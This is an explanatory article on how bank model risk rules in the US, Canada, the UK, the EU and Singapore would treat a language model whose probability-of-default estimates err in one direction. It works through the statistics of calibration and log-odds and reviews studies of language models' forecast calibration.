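# How Bank Model Risk Management Would Treat a Language Model with Biased Probabilities

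## What are model risk management and signed bias?

Model risk management (MRM) is a bank's system for identifying, testing, approving, limiting and monitoring the models it relies on. The term also covers the guidance that banking supervisors publish on the subject. A model here is a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower defaults or the value of a bond that rarely trades. Banks use these estimates to make loans, set prices and decide how much capital to hold, so a bad estimate can cost them money.

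Supervisors wrote most of this guidance with single-purpose statistical models in mind, typically formulas that a bank fits to its own records of past loans. A large language model instead learns from vast amounts of text, and its users direct it to a task with written instructions. Like those models, it can estimate a small firm's probability of default (PD) from the firm's accounts and loan application. The PD is the chance that the firm fails to repay within a set period, usually twelve months. If the model's PDs err consistently in one direction, it has a signed bias, and the bank has to decide what its rules on model risk require.

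### Model risk and the guidance on it

Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. This is in substance the definition in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks. The guidance names two main causes. A model may contain a fundamental error, introduced at any stage from the choice of theory to the computer code. Or people may misuse a sound model, for instance by applying it to products or markets it wasn't designed for. A lender that applies a language model to credit files runs both risks, since nobody designed the model specifically to forecast defaults.

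Japan's Financial Services Agency (FSA, 2024) describes a model change at Silicon Valley Bank, the Californian lender that failed in March 2023. In April 2022, as interest rates were rising, the bank changed a model's assumptions without adequate grounds. The change reduced the measured mismatch in duration (roughly, how far a value moves when interest rates move) between assets and liabilities, which made the bank's interest-rate risk look smaller. The control staff responsible for reviewing the model and its assumptions did too little to check it. The agency calls this model risk in a broad sense, because the problem was how the bank governed the model. The error also had a direction. It made risk look smaller, and a growing business has little reason to question an error of that kind.

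Such an error does wider damage when many firms share it. The Japanese FSA's *Principles for Model Risk Management* (2021) describes how improper models could lead a whole market to underestimate risk and accumulate it until a sudden reversal.

The OCC issued guidance on credit scoring in 1997 and on model validation in 2000. The 2011 document, which bankers know by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, also covered model development, use and governance. Earlier publications had concentrated on validation, as the Federal Reserve explained in its covering letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another US federal bank supervisor, adopted SR 11-7 in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

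SR 11-7 influenced a small group of other countries. The consultancy Protiviti (2022) notes that Japan's principles drew on it but applied only to large institutions whose failure would destabilize the financial system, whereas SR 11-7 covered banks of every size. *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), found that only a few national authorities had guidelines on model risk. It reviewed those of Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States, and found the same elements in each. The British guidelines, *SS1/23* (2023) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), have been in force since May 2024. The current version of the Canadian guidelines, *Guideline E-23* from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect in May 2027.

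In April 2026 the US agencies replaced SR 11-7 (2011) with the Federal Reserve's shorter *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which excludes generative AI from its scope. The new guidance keeps most of the old vocabulary, but the 2011 text explains it more fully.

### How a model passes through a bank

A bank must first recognize that it has a model. Staff then enter it in the model inventory, a register of models in use or under development, and give it a risk rating, which determines how rigorous later checks are. Each model has an owner, whom the PRA describes as the individual accountable for its development, implementation and use. The developer designs the model, tests it and documents its assumptions and limits. When the bank buys a language model from a vendor, much of the developer's work shifts to writing the instructions, choosing the input documents and deciding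 how to obtain a number from the model.

The next step is validation, an independent assessment of whether the model works as intended and within what limits. According to the PRA, validators should take no part in developing the model and have no stake in whether it is approved. They report their findings to an approver, often a committee, who can accept the model, reject it or attach conditions.

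The Federal Reserve and OCC's 2011 guidance is stricter than OSFI's about approving flawed models. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank should not use a model with significant deficiencies, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until it resolves them. It should reject a model whose deficiencies are too severe to address within its framework. Under OSFI's guidance, an approver may accept a model with known weaknesses if other safeguards compensate for them or if the people responsible can justify using it anyway. A bank that knows its model's PDs tend to be too low would have to justify approval on one of those two grounds.

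After a model is approved, users such as loan officers see its PDs and act on them. The 2011 guidance treated users' questions as a useful extra test of the model, but warned that users are less likely to challenge an output that works to their advantage. A loan officer with a lending target, for example, has little reason to complain that the PDs look too low. Officers also sometimes overrule the model. The bank should track these overrides, because if they consistently improve on the model's performance, the model probably needs revision.

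Monitoring continues for as long as the model is in use. Japan's FSA assigns routine monitoring to the first line of defence, which consists of the model's owners, developers and users. The second line, independent control staff, revalidates the model and can restrict or reject its use if it finds material deficiencies. Internal audit, the third line, examines whether the whole arrangement works but does not repeat the validators' tests. The board of directors is ultimately responsible, though in practice it delegates most of the work to senior management.

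A bank retires a model that fails badly, repeatedly breaches its limits, is overridden too often or goes out of date. OSFI expects the bank to keep the old model and its documentation for a set period as a benchmark or fallback, and to watch for effects on anything downstream that used its outputs.

Model validators use the term effective challenge for critical review by people who can identify a model's faults and get them fixed. Under the 2011 guidance, it depended on incentives, competence and influence. The Federal Reserve now lists expertise, independence and standing, which are much the same criteria. Conceptual soundness is the quality of a model's design, assumptions and data, considered apart from its results.

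Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what later happened. Back-testing is a form of outcomes analysis that uses a period not used to build the model and an interval that matches the forecast, so a twelve-month probability of default takes at least twelve months to back-test. Benchmarking compares the model's outputs with those of another model or source on the same cases. A difference is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which output is wrong, because the benchmark is also a prediction.

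When outcomes analysis finds a discrepancy, the validator has to determine whether it happened by chance or whether something in the model will keep causing it. The Federal Reserve's current text lists adjustment, recalibration and redevelopment as possible responses to "persistent deviations" beyond a bank's own thresholds. Signed bias is a particularly simple kind of persistent deviation.

### Signed bias, with an example

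In an invented example, a lender has a language model read the files of 2,000 small businesses and state a twelve-month PD for each. For simplicity, every firm has a true PD of 4% and receives a stated PD of 3%. Using the model's figures, the lender would expect 60 defaults over the year, when the right expectation is 80. A real lender would not know the true PD.

Signed bias is the average of predicted probability minus true probability. Here it is 3% − 4%, or −1 percentage point. The minus sign means the model understates the risk.

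Percentage points are an awkward unit for this, because their weight depends on where they fall. One point is a quarter of a 4% risk and a fortieth of a 40% risk, and taking one point away from a PD of 0.5% leaves a negative probability, which is meaningless. Statisticians therefore usually measure such a bias in log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. For the lender:

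- stated odds: 0.03/0.97 = 0.0309, with log-odds of −3.476
- true odds: 0.04/0.96 = 0.0417, with log-odds of −3.178

The stated log-odds minus the true log-odds is −0.298, or about −0.30, so the true odds are about 1.35 times the stated odds. Log-odds shifted by any amount still convert back to a probability between 0 and 1.

Treating the borrowers as alike slightly affects the result, because the log-odds of an average PD generally differ from the average of the individual log-odds. If half the firms had a true PD of 1% and half 7%, the average would still be 4%, but shifting each firm's log-odds by −0.298 would give an average stated PD of about 3.02% rather than 3.00%. The discrepancy is small at these levels and grows as borrowers become more varied.

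### Other errors that resemble it

Random error has no consistent direction. Suppose the model gave half of these identical firms a PD of 2% and the other half 6%. Every PD would be wrong by two points, but the average would be 4%, so the lender would correctly expect 80 defaults. Random errors tend to cancel as a portfolio grows, while errors from a signed bias add up. The lender's forecast is 20 defaults too low on 2,000 loans and would be 40 too low on 4,000 similar loans. Chance also affects the defaults themselves, so even with a perfect model the lender would rarely see exactly 80 in a given year.

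An overconfident model predicts low PDs that are too low and high PDs that are too high. If half the firms had a true PD of 2% and the other half 6%, the model might predict 1% and 7%. Its average prediction would still be correct at 4%, so its signed bias would be zero.

In lending, however, the two errors are easy to confuse. One common form of overconfidence pushes every probability away from 50%, which amounts to multiplying the log-odds by a number greater than one. Nearly all small-business PDs lie far below 50%, so this kind of overconfidence pushes nearly all of them down, and the portfolio shows a negative signed bias as a result. A multiplier of 1.094 turns a true 4% into a stated 3%, exactly as the constant shift does. Only borrowers at other levels of risk reveal the difference:

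| True PD | Stated PD after a constant shift of −0.298 | Stated PD after multiplying log-odds by 1.094 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.74% | 0.65% |
| 4% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 15.7% | 18.0% |
| 60% | 52.7% | 60.9% |

The shift lowers every PD in the table, while the multiplier raises the one above 50%. A validator who had only the lender's two averages, 3% and 4%, could not tell which error the model has.

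"Bias" also commonly means the unfair treatment of groups, as when OSFI warns that unwanted bias in data can lead to unfair outputs. Signed bias is different because it is an average over all borrowers, regardless of who they are. Suppose the 2,000 firms are split equally between two regions, each with a true default rate of 4%, and the model's PDs average 3% in one region and 5% in the other. The signed bias over the whole portfolio is zero, but the regions' average PDs differ by two points, and firms in the second region may pay more for credit or fail to get it. The model in the running example has a signed bias but no disparity between groups, because it understates every firm's risk by the same amount.

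### Why ranking measures miss it

Validators check a PD model for both calibration and discrimination. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the frequencies that occur, so about 3% of the borrowers with a PD of 3% should default. Discrimination, in the statistical sense, is the ability to rank risky borrowers above safe ones. Tasche (2006), in *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates*, observed that the financial industry had come to understand a rating system's predictive ability as the combination of these two properties. A model can have either without the other. For example, a model that gave every borrower in a mixed portfolio the portfolio's true average PD would have no signed bias but could not discriminate at all.

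A constant shift in log-odds damages calibration but does not change discrimination. If borrower A has higher log-odds of default than borrower B, adding the same constant c to both keeps A's log-odds higher. Probability rises with log-odds, so A's probability of default also stays higher. This holds for any two borrowers, whatever the size or sign of c. In the second column of the table, for example, every PD has fallen and the order is the same.

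The usual measures of discrimination depend only on that order. The best known is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of defaulters that each cut-off correctly flags against the share of sound borrowers that it wrongly flags. Tasche explains that the AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a worse score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. It therefore stays the same if every pair of borrowers keeps its order. The Gini coefficient, which bankers also call the accuracy ratio, is 2 × AUC − 1, so it stays the same too. In Tasche's illustration, the AUC is 0.668 and the Gini is 0.336. Subtracting 0.30, or even 3.0, from every borrower's log-odds would leave both figures unchanged.

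This holds only if the constant is the same for every borrower. If the model subtracted 0.6 from the log-odds of restaurants and nothing from those of shops, it would give a restaurant with a true PD of 5% a PD of 2.8%, below a shop with a correct 4%. The model would then rank the two in the wrong order, which would usually lower the AUC.

Whether an intact ranking is good enough depends on how the lender uses the PDs. The 2011 guidance matched the measure to the use, with accuracy for models that forecast values and discriminatory power for models that rank risks. If the lender uses the PDs only to decide which files a credit officer reads first, the bias has no effect. If it approves every firm with a stated PD below 5%, the same shift gives a firm with a true PD of 6% a stated PD of 4.5%, and the lender makes a loan it would have refused under its policy had the stated PD been correct.

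## Do banking rules on model risk cover language models?

Whether model risk rules apply to the lender's 3% depends on the country and, in some places, on how the lender uses the number. The US guidance excludes generative AI, which includes language models. The Canadian and British guidelines define a model broadly enough to include language models. The European Union has separate rules for capital models, for automated lending decisions and for AI that scores individuals. Singapore has proposed guidelines specifically for AI.

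### The US guidance and its footnote

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) jointly issued their current model risk guidance on 17 April 2026 (SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve, Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC). The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic, and deterministic rules and software that don't use such theory.

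On those words alone, the lender's language model would probably qualify. Its developers trained it by statistical methods, it is complex, and a PD is a quantitative estimate. The 2011 definition would have fitted it even better. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's memo *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the older definition did not require complexity, and it covered methods based on qualitative information or expert judgement as long as the output was quantitative. A system that reads a business plan and returns a PD of 3% closely matches that description.

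Language models would otherwise meet the new definition, but a footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps with limited supervision. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving." The guidance still covers traditional statistical models and AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. Whether it applies therefore depends on the technology rather than the output. For example, it applies if a logistic regression, the standard statistical formula for the probability of a yes-or-no event, gives a firm a PD of 3%, but not if a language model gives the same firm the same PD for the same loan.

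The agencies do not define "generative", and some designs are hard to classify. For example, a developer can replace the part of a language model that produces text with a layer that outputs a default probability, and train that layer on the lender's past loans. Because the resulting model cannot write text, a bank could reasonably treat it as non-generative AI, and therefore as covered, even though nearly all of its parameters came from a language model. The lender in the running example cannot make this argument, because its model states each PD in text.

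Banks still have to manage the risks of tools that the footnote excludes from the guidance. Under the same footnote, a bank's own "risk management and governance practices" should guide its choice of controls for those tools. Sullivan & Cromwell read this as leaving generative AI subject to the expectations that apply to banks in general. Those expectations are much less specific than the guidance. The guidance describes outcomes analysis for an ordinary PD model and the possible responses to persistent deviations, but a bank has to decide for itself whether to do any of this for a language model.

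Even for conventional models, the agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, though it may also be relevant to a smaller bank that uses many complex models or does business outside traditional community banking. The Federal Reserve and the OCC set no asset threshold in their 2011 guidance, and the FDIC set one of $1 billion when it adopted that guidance in 2017. A lender with 2,000 small-business loans could easily fall below the new threshold, and the guidance might then have little relevance to any of its models.

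Examiners cannot enforce the guidance. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They may still criticize a bank for violations of law or for unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. That exception rests on banking law and is only restated in the guidance, so a bank could hardly escape it by pointing out that its model was generative.

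The exception is more useful against large errors than small ones. If each of the lender's loans is $100,000 and the lender loses 40% of a loan when the firm defaults, the 20 defaults missing from its forecast would cost it $800,000. That loss could seriously hurt a small lender but would be negligible for a bank with $50 billion in assets. Sanneh (2026) reported in *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks* that a new joint rule from the OCC and the FDIC raises the threshold for formal supervisory criticism and gives banks more of the responsibility for managing nonmaterial risks. A signed bias of one percentage point could persist for years at a large bank without reaching that threshold.

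Rules on suppliers could also cover a language model that a bank buys or rents. Under the model risk guidance, a bank should understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance, and should keep checking its outcomes, even when the vendor withholds the code. However, the footnote excludes generative AI from all of that guidance, including the section on vendor models. The separate guidance on third-party risk doesn't depend on a definition of "model", and the agencies are revising it. According to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026), they gave the public more time in November to comment on a new version.

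### What US examiners use for AI

Examiners began asking banks about AI without waiting for new guidance. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that they were asking these questions during routine examinations. In November, the OCC gave its own examiners a framework for the questions in Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026).

The OCC uses "Super Intelligence" in the framework's title for what US law already calls artificial intelligence, together with the technology's promise and growing capabilities. It took the term from a recent executive order and does not use it to mean machines that surpass human ability. Credit decisions come first in the framework's list of uses that examiners may review. The OCC explains that the principles in the April guidance apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so the new framework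 is "more applicable" to generative or agentic AI. An OCC examiner may therefore ask about a language model that estimates PDs at a national bank.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarizes the framework's sixteen components, one of which brings back some model risk management. It says certain model risk management principles "may be instructive" for developing, validating, governing and monitoring an AI system. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of that work to the possible consequences and to how quickly the system changes. It may also consider that the system depends on outside suppliers or can give different answers to the same question. Because the wording is permissive throughout, a lender could tell an examiner that it chose a lighter test than comparing its model's predicted default probabilities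 with actual defaults.

Under the framework, a bank may classify the risk of an AI use by its potential consequences, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", meaning how far decisions pass from people to the system. These factors matter more than technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate payments may present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

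The lender's model could fall at either end of that scale with the same bias, depending on whether its PDs only set the order in which a credit officer reads files or trigger automatic approval below 5%. Having an officer review each PD before approval would count as strong oversight and might lower the model's classification, but that would be too generous for signed bias. Each firm either repays or defaults, so no single file can show whether its PD should have been 3% or 4%, and an officer who reads a sensible file with a PD of 3% has no reason to object. Monitoring fits the problem better because signed bias is an average and, according to Morrison Foerster's summary, monitoring may cover average performance as well as rare events that could cause serious harm.

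The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), and the framework created no enforceable standards. A bank can use it mainly to prepare for an examiner's questions.

The OCC supervises only banks with a national or other federal charter. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). Every state bank with insured deposits also has a federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. In September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the state agencies' umbrella group, published questions, document lists and risk tiers that state examiners may use. Many state-supervised banks are well below the $30 billion threshold, so these materials may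 matter more to them than the federal guidance.

Further federal guidance may follow. In April the OCC announced that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management generally and banks' use of generative and agentic AI in particular. Such a request gathers evidence and views from the public but sets no rules. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026.

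### A language model's score inside a scorecard

Many lenders would use a language model's PD as one input to a scorecard, a statistical formula that combines several facts about a borrower into a single PD. The scorecard is a traditional quantitative model, so the US guidance covers it. The agencies have not addressed whether the guidance then also covers the language model that supplies the input.

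The footnote excludes generative AI models and makes no exception for those that feed a covered model, which supports a bank that leaves the language model out. Several other passages support including it. The agencies treat the quality of a model's inputs as part of its inherent risk. They include data selection in the review of conceptual soundness and a critical assessment of input data in model testing. Their section on vendors covers purchased data and parameter values as well as complete models.

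These passages are compatible if the bank treats the language model's score as data. The language model then needs no inventory entry or validation of its own, but whoever validates the scorecard has to ask whether the score is accurate, relevant and stable. This seems the most natural reading, and it gives the validator real work to do, as a simple scorecard shows:

log-odds of default = a + 0.5 × s + other terms

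Here s is the log-odds of the language model's PD, and a is a constant that the bank estimates, along with the weights, from past loans. The language model understates every firm's log-odds by 0.298, as before. When the bank fits the scorecard to actual defaults, a comes out higher by 0.5 × 0.298, or 0.149. This exactly offsets the error in the input, so the scorecard gives the firms their correct PD of 4%. A validator who checks only the scorecard's results will find no bias.

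If the vendor updates the language model and its bias doubles to −0.596, the scorecard's log-odds fall by 0.149 because a no longer offsets the whole error. The scorecard now assigns a PD of about 3.5% to a firm whose true PD is 4%, and the lender expects 69 defaults among its 2,000 borrowers when it should expect 80. The bank hasn't changed the scorecard, a covered model, but it has become biased because the excluded language model changed. Validating the score as data therefore has to include finding out when the vendor changes the model that produces it.

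The order of the steps also matters. If the scorecard runs first and the language model then adjusts the scorecard's PD after reading the file, the final number comes from generative AI and falls outside the guidance. The lender could also replace the scorecard with a simple rule that approves any firm to which the language model gives a PD below 5%. The footnote excludes the language model, and the definition excludes the rule unless an economic or financial theory underlies the 5% cut-off. An automated lending decision could then fall entirely outside the guidance, even though the language model's PD would influence the decision more than it did as one of several inputs.

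In April 2026 the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring, which dealt with scorecards more specifically.

### The dispute over the exclusion

In ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026), Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, welcomed the new guidance's explicit exclusion of generative and agentic AI. He argued that supervisors often judged banks' AI under a framework older than generative AI, which created "a great deal of regulatory uncertainty" and made it harder for banks to innovate. He said the clearer scope helps banks of all sizes, especially community banks.

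Some regulators shared the complaint about the old guidance. In *How Actionability Can Build Trust in Generative AI*, Michael Hsu, who headed the OCC as Acting Comptroller from 2021 to 2025, named uncertainty about model risk management, and SR 11-7 in particular, as a barrier to adoption. He wanted regulators to take an outcomes-based approach, which is different from removing the technology from the guidance. Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*, reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has favoured lighter oversight for low-risk uses of AI. Using a PD to decide who gets a loan is hard to describe as low-risk, so her argument offers little support for excluding the lender's model.

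Critics object mainly to the lack of a replacement. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, accepts that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models was slowing careful adoption and that the OCC was right to remove a framework that did not fit. But it argues that putting nothing in its place is dangerous. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks relied on models that underestimated how far losses would occur together under stress, and too few people challenged them. The article presents the 2011 guidance as the response to that failure. The failure closely parallels signed bias, since in both cases the models made risk look too small.

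The article also doubts that exclusion gives banks much freedom. It predicts that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and challenges its generative AI, on grounds of safety and soundness, and the OCC's November framework has largely confirmed this. Its legal argument is weaker. It notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, classified SR 11-7 as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, and infers that such guidance carries full supervisory expectations whatever its label. But that Act lets Congress review and reject agency rules, and its definition of a rule includes many non-binding statements, so the classification does not make the guidance enforceable.

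RealClearMarkets' *Bank Regulatory Rules Perilously Bereft of AI Guidance* (May 2026) was harsher, concluding that the rulebook "no longer covers what banks actually do". That goes too far, because the guidance still covers conventional credit scorecards and non-generative machine learning, which banks continue to rely on. The article also gives the agencies too much credit on generative AI. It says they told firms to rely on existing model risk practices, but the footnote refers only to risk management and governance practices, which is a much looser instruction.

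Others place the responsibility on banks and examiners, who already have it. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepted that regulators see definitive guidance as impractical while the technology is changing so fast, but argued that banks must still confront the risks. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argued that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

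Neither side has measured the harm it fears. Nichols gives no figure for projects that the old guidance stopped, and the American Banker article cites no bank that lost money because the new guidance left something out. The article's most striking numbers come from a Deloitte report on companies in general, which found that close to three-quarters planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, while only 21% had a mature way of governing them.

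The argument that the guidance fits generative AI poorly is strongest against requirements to examine a model's theory and development data, which the bank may be unable to see. It is weaker against a test for signed bias, because comparing predicted PDs with later defaults requires only the predictions and the defaults. The agencies could have exempted generative AI from the requirements on theory and data but kept this comparison. That would have been closer to what Hsu wanted. A bank could still have ignored the guidance, since it is not enforceable, but the bank's validators would have had an official text to cite when they asked for the comparison.

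### Canada and the United Kingdom

OSFI's Guideline E-23 defines a model as an application of assumptions or statistical techniques, expressly including AI and machine learning methods, that processes input data to generate results. The results need not be numbers, so the language model would still count as a model in Canada if it wrote "low risk" instead of 3%.

OSFI's Guideline E-23 will apply from 1 May 2027 to federally regulated financial institutions, which include insurers as well as banks. It sets no asset threshold like the American one, but OSFI expects institutions to match their effort to their size and each model's risk. If a language model's score feeds a scorecard, both are models, and the bank has to identify and rate each. E-23 is supervisory guidance, not a statute, but unlike the US agencies, OSFI has not promised to refrain from criticizing institutions that depart from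 it.

The PRA's definition of a model in SS1/23 starts much like the American one of 2011. It describes a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories and techniques to input data, but the result only has to be an "output", which may be qualitative. A language model that produces PDs easily fits this definition. SS1/23 also asks firms to consider applying the relevant parts of their framework to rules and algorithms that do not meet the definition but materially affect decisions. This could cover the lender's 5% cut-off, which can fall outside the US guidance.

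SS1/23 applies only to UK banks, building societies and large investment firms that have the PRA's permission to use internal models for regulatory capital, the minimum funding from shareholders that a bank must hold against losses. For these firms, it covers models across the business, including those that have nothing to do with capital. It does not apply to a small lender that uses the standard capital formulas, even if that lender relies heavily on a language model. As well as validation, SS1/23 covers adjustments for known weaknesses and restrictions on use.

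### The European Union and Singapore

In the EU, the strictest rules apply to models that determine regulatory capital. A bank needs its supervisor's permission to use its own PDs for this purpose, and the legal definition of the "rating system" behind them includes methods, controls, data collection and computer systems. A language model that contributes to such a PD would be part of the rating system, whether it produces the final figure or supplies an input to a scorecard. The European Central Bank, which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, explains how it applies the law in its guide to internal models, though the guide, unlike the law, is not binding on banks. A July 2025 revision added a section on machine learning, under which banks should be able to explain such models adequately and show that their performance justifies their complexity.

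If the lender uses its PDs only to approve and price loans, the guide does not apply. The European Banking Authority's 2020 guidelines on loan origination do apply, because they cover automated models for creditworthiness assessments and credit decisions. Under these guidelines, a bank should understand a model's method, inputs, assumptions and limitations, and check the quality of its output. The guidelines do not exclude generative AI.

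The EU's AI Act adds duties that depend on who the borrower is. It classes as high-risk any AI system intended to evaluate the creditworthiness or establish the credit score of natural persons, meaning human beings rather than companies, except systems that detect fraud. The lender's model is probably in this category if some of its 2,000 small businesses are sole traders, who borrow in their own names, but not if all of them are limited companies. High-risk systems must meet requirements on accuracy, data quality, documentation and human oversight. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest.

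The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial supervisor, avoided the question of what counts as a model by proposing guidelines on AI risk management, which it published for consultation in November 2025. The guidelines would apply to all financial institutions and cover generative AI and AI agents. Institutions would have a twelve-month transition period after the final version is published. They would rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. A language model that sets PDs for loan approvals would be covered and would probably rate highly on all three.

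### The texts compared

| Document | Date | Legal force | Definition or scope | Is a language model's PD inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: SR 26-2 / OCC Bulletin 2026-13 | 17 April 2026 | Guidance; not enforceable | Complex quantitative method producing quantitative estimates | No; as an input to a scorecard, probably as data |
| US: OCC Bulletin 2026-54 | 4 November 2026 | Aid for examiners; no expectations for banks | AI in ordinary banking business | Yes, at banks the OCC supervises |
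| US: state examiners' playbook | September 2026 | Aid for examiners | Banks' use of AI | Yes, at state-supervised banks |
| Canada: E-23 | Effective 1 May 2027 | Supervisory guideline | Assumptions or statistical techniques, including AI, that turn data into results | Yes |
| UK: SS1/23 | In force since May 2024 | Supervisory expectations | Quantitative method producing any output | Yes, at firms with permission for internal capital models |
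| EU: ECB guide to internal models | Revised July 2025 | Non-binding guide to binding law | Rating systems and other models for regulatory capital | Only if the bank uses it for capital |
| EU: EBA loan origination guidelines | 2020 | Supervisory guidelines | Automated models for credit decisions | Yes |
| EU: AI Act | Adopted 2024; credit duties set for 2 August 2026, postponement proposed | Binding law | AI that assesses the creditworthiness of natural persons | Yes for individuals and probably sole traders; no for companies |
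| Singapore: AI risk guidelines | Proposed November 2025 | Proposed supervisory guidelines | AI, including generative AI and agents | Yes, as proposed |

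## Which way do language models' probabilities err, and by how much?

The running example assumes that the lender's model assigns a PD of 3% to firms whose true PD is 4%. Real language models err in both directions, often by several percentage points, and the direction changes with the model, the task and the wording of the question. Very little of the evidence comes from lending.

Much of the evidence also doesn't show whether the probabilities are too high or too low. Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 and a non-event as 0. If every borrower has a true default probability of 4%, a model that states 3% and a model that states 5% both have an expected Brier score of 0.0385, while a perfect model would score 0.0384. The bias barely changes the score, and its direction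 makes no difference. The expected calibration error, another common measure, also leaves out direction. It sorts forecasts into bands, takes the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each band, and averages the gaps after dropping their signs. To see the direction, a reader needs the average forecast and the share of forecast events that happened.

### Forecasts of real events

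*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026) gives both figures for four recent models. In October 2026, Fezzi showed them the design details of 675 late-stage cancer trials and asked for the chance that each trial would run to completion, as a whole number from 0 to 100. Every model's average was below the actual completion rate of 75.4%, so all four overstated the chance that a trial would stop early. The table shows the results as the chance of stopping, the bad outcome, so that they can be compared directly with a PD. The actual share of trials that stopped was 24.6%.

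| Model | Average stated chance of stopping | Signed bias (points) | Gap in log-odds | Expected calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34.2% | +9.6 | +0.47 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.6% | +4.0 | +0.21 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 30.6% | +6.0 | +0.30 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.7% | +8.1 | +0.40 | 21.9 |

The log-odds gaps are calculated from the averages, so they are only approximate for cases this varied. Gemini's gap is the same size as the lender's bias of −0.298 but has the opposite sign.

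Claude's calibration error equaled its signed bias, which means its forecasts erred in the same direction in practically every probability band. DeepSeek's calibration error was much larger than its bias because it answered 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials. The models could often identify the trials from their training data, which probably made these averages more accurate than they would be for unfamiliar cases.

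Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market, all of which resolved after the models' training data ended. Nel prompted the models for the probability of "yes" as a number from 0 to 100. The questions resolved yes 40% of the time, and the published bands for Claude Opus 4.5 imply an average forecast of 44%. With 300 questions, chance alone could easily produce this four-point gap.

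Claude gave 36 questions an average probability of 5%, which implies about two events, but seven happened. It gave another 20 questions an average of 95%, but only 70% of those events happened. Most of a lender's default probabilities are low, and in that range Claude understated the risk, even though its overall average was slightly too high.

Nel reports a far larger calibration error for GPT-5.2 (39.5 points, against 12 for Claude), but that figure probably reflects a misunderstanding of the question. GPT-5.2 gave only one number below 50, yet it answered 65% of the questions correctly when only 40% resolved yes. It must often have answered "no" and given a high number, which makes sense only if the number was its confidence in that answer. A bank could have the same problem, since an output of 90 could mean either a 90% chance of default or 90% confidence that the firm will repay.

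A 2024 study by Schoenegger and co-authors suggests that models generally lean towards "yes". Twelve models answered 31 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and their average forecast was significantly above 50%, although the outcomes split almost evenly. Newer results do not show such a lean across models. Claude's four points on Kalshi could be due to chance, and all four of Fezzi's models underestimated the probability of completion, the event they were asked about. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested yes-or-no answers rather than probabilities and found that models leaned towards "no" in English, whereas people tend to agree. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no".

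ForecastBench is a continuing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records). By July 2026 several systems were statistically tied with the superforecasters on accuracy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But an accuracy score does not show whether a system's probabilities are too high or too low. Entrants may also search for news, combine several models and adjust the result. The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which also matched superforecasters, includes a statistical correction for the models' biases. Some models copied the market prices in their prompts. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* quotes the organizers' finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. A high rank on ForecastBench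 is therefore poor evidence of how an unaided model would judge a loan file.

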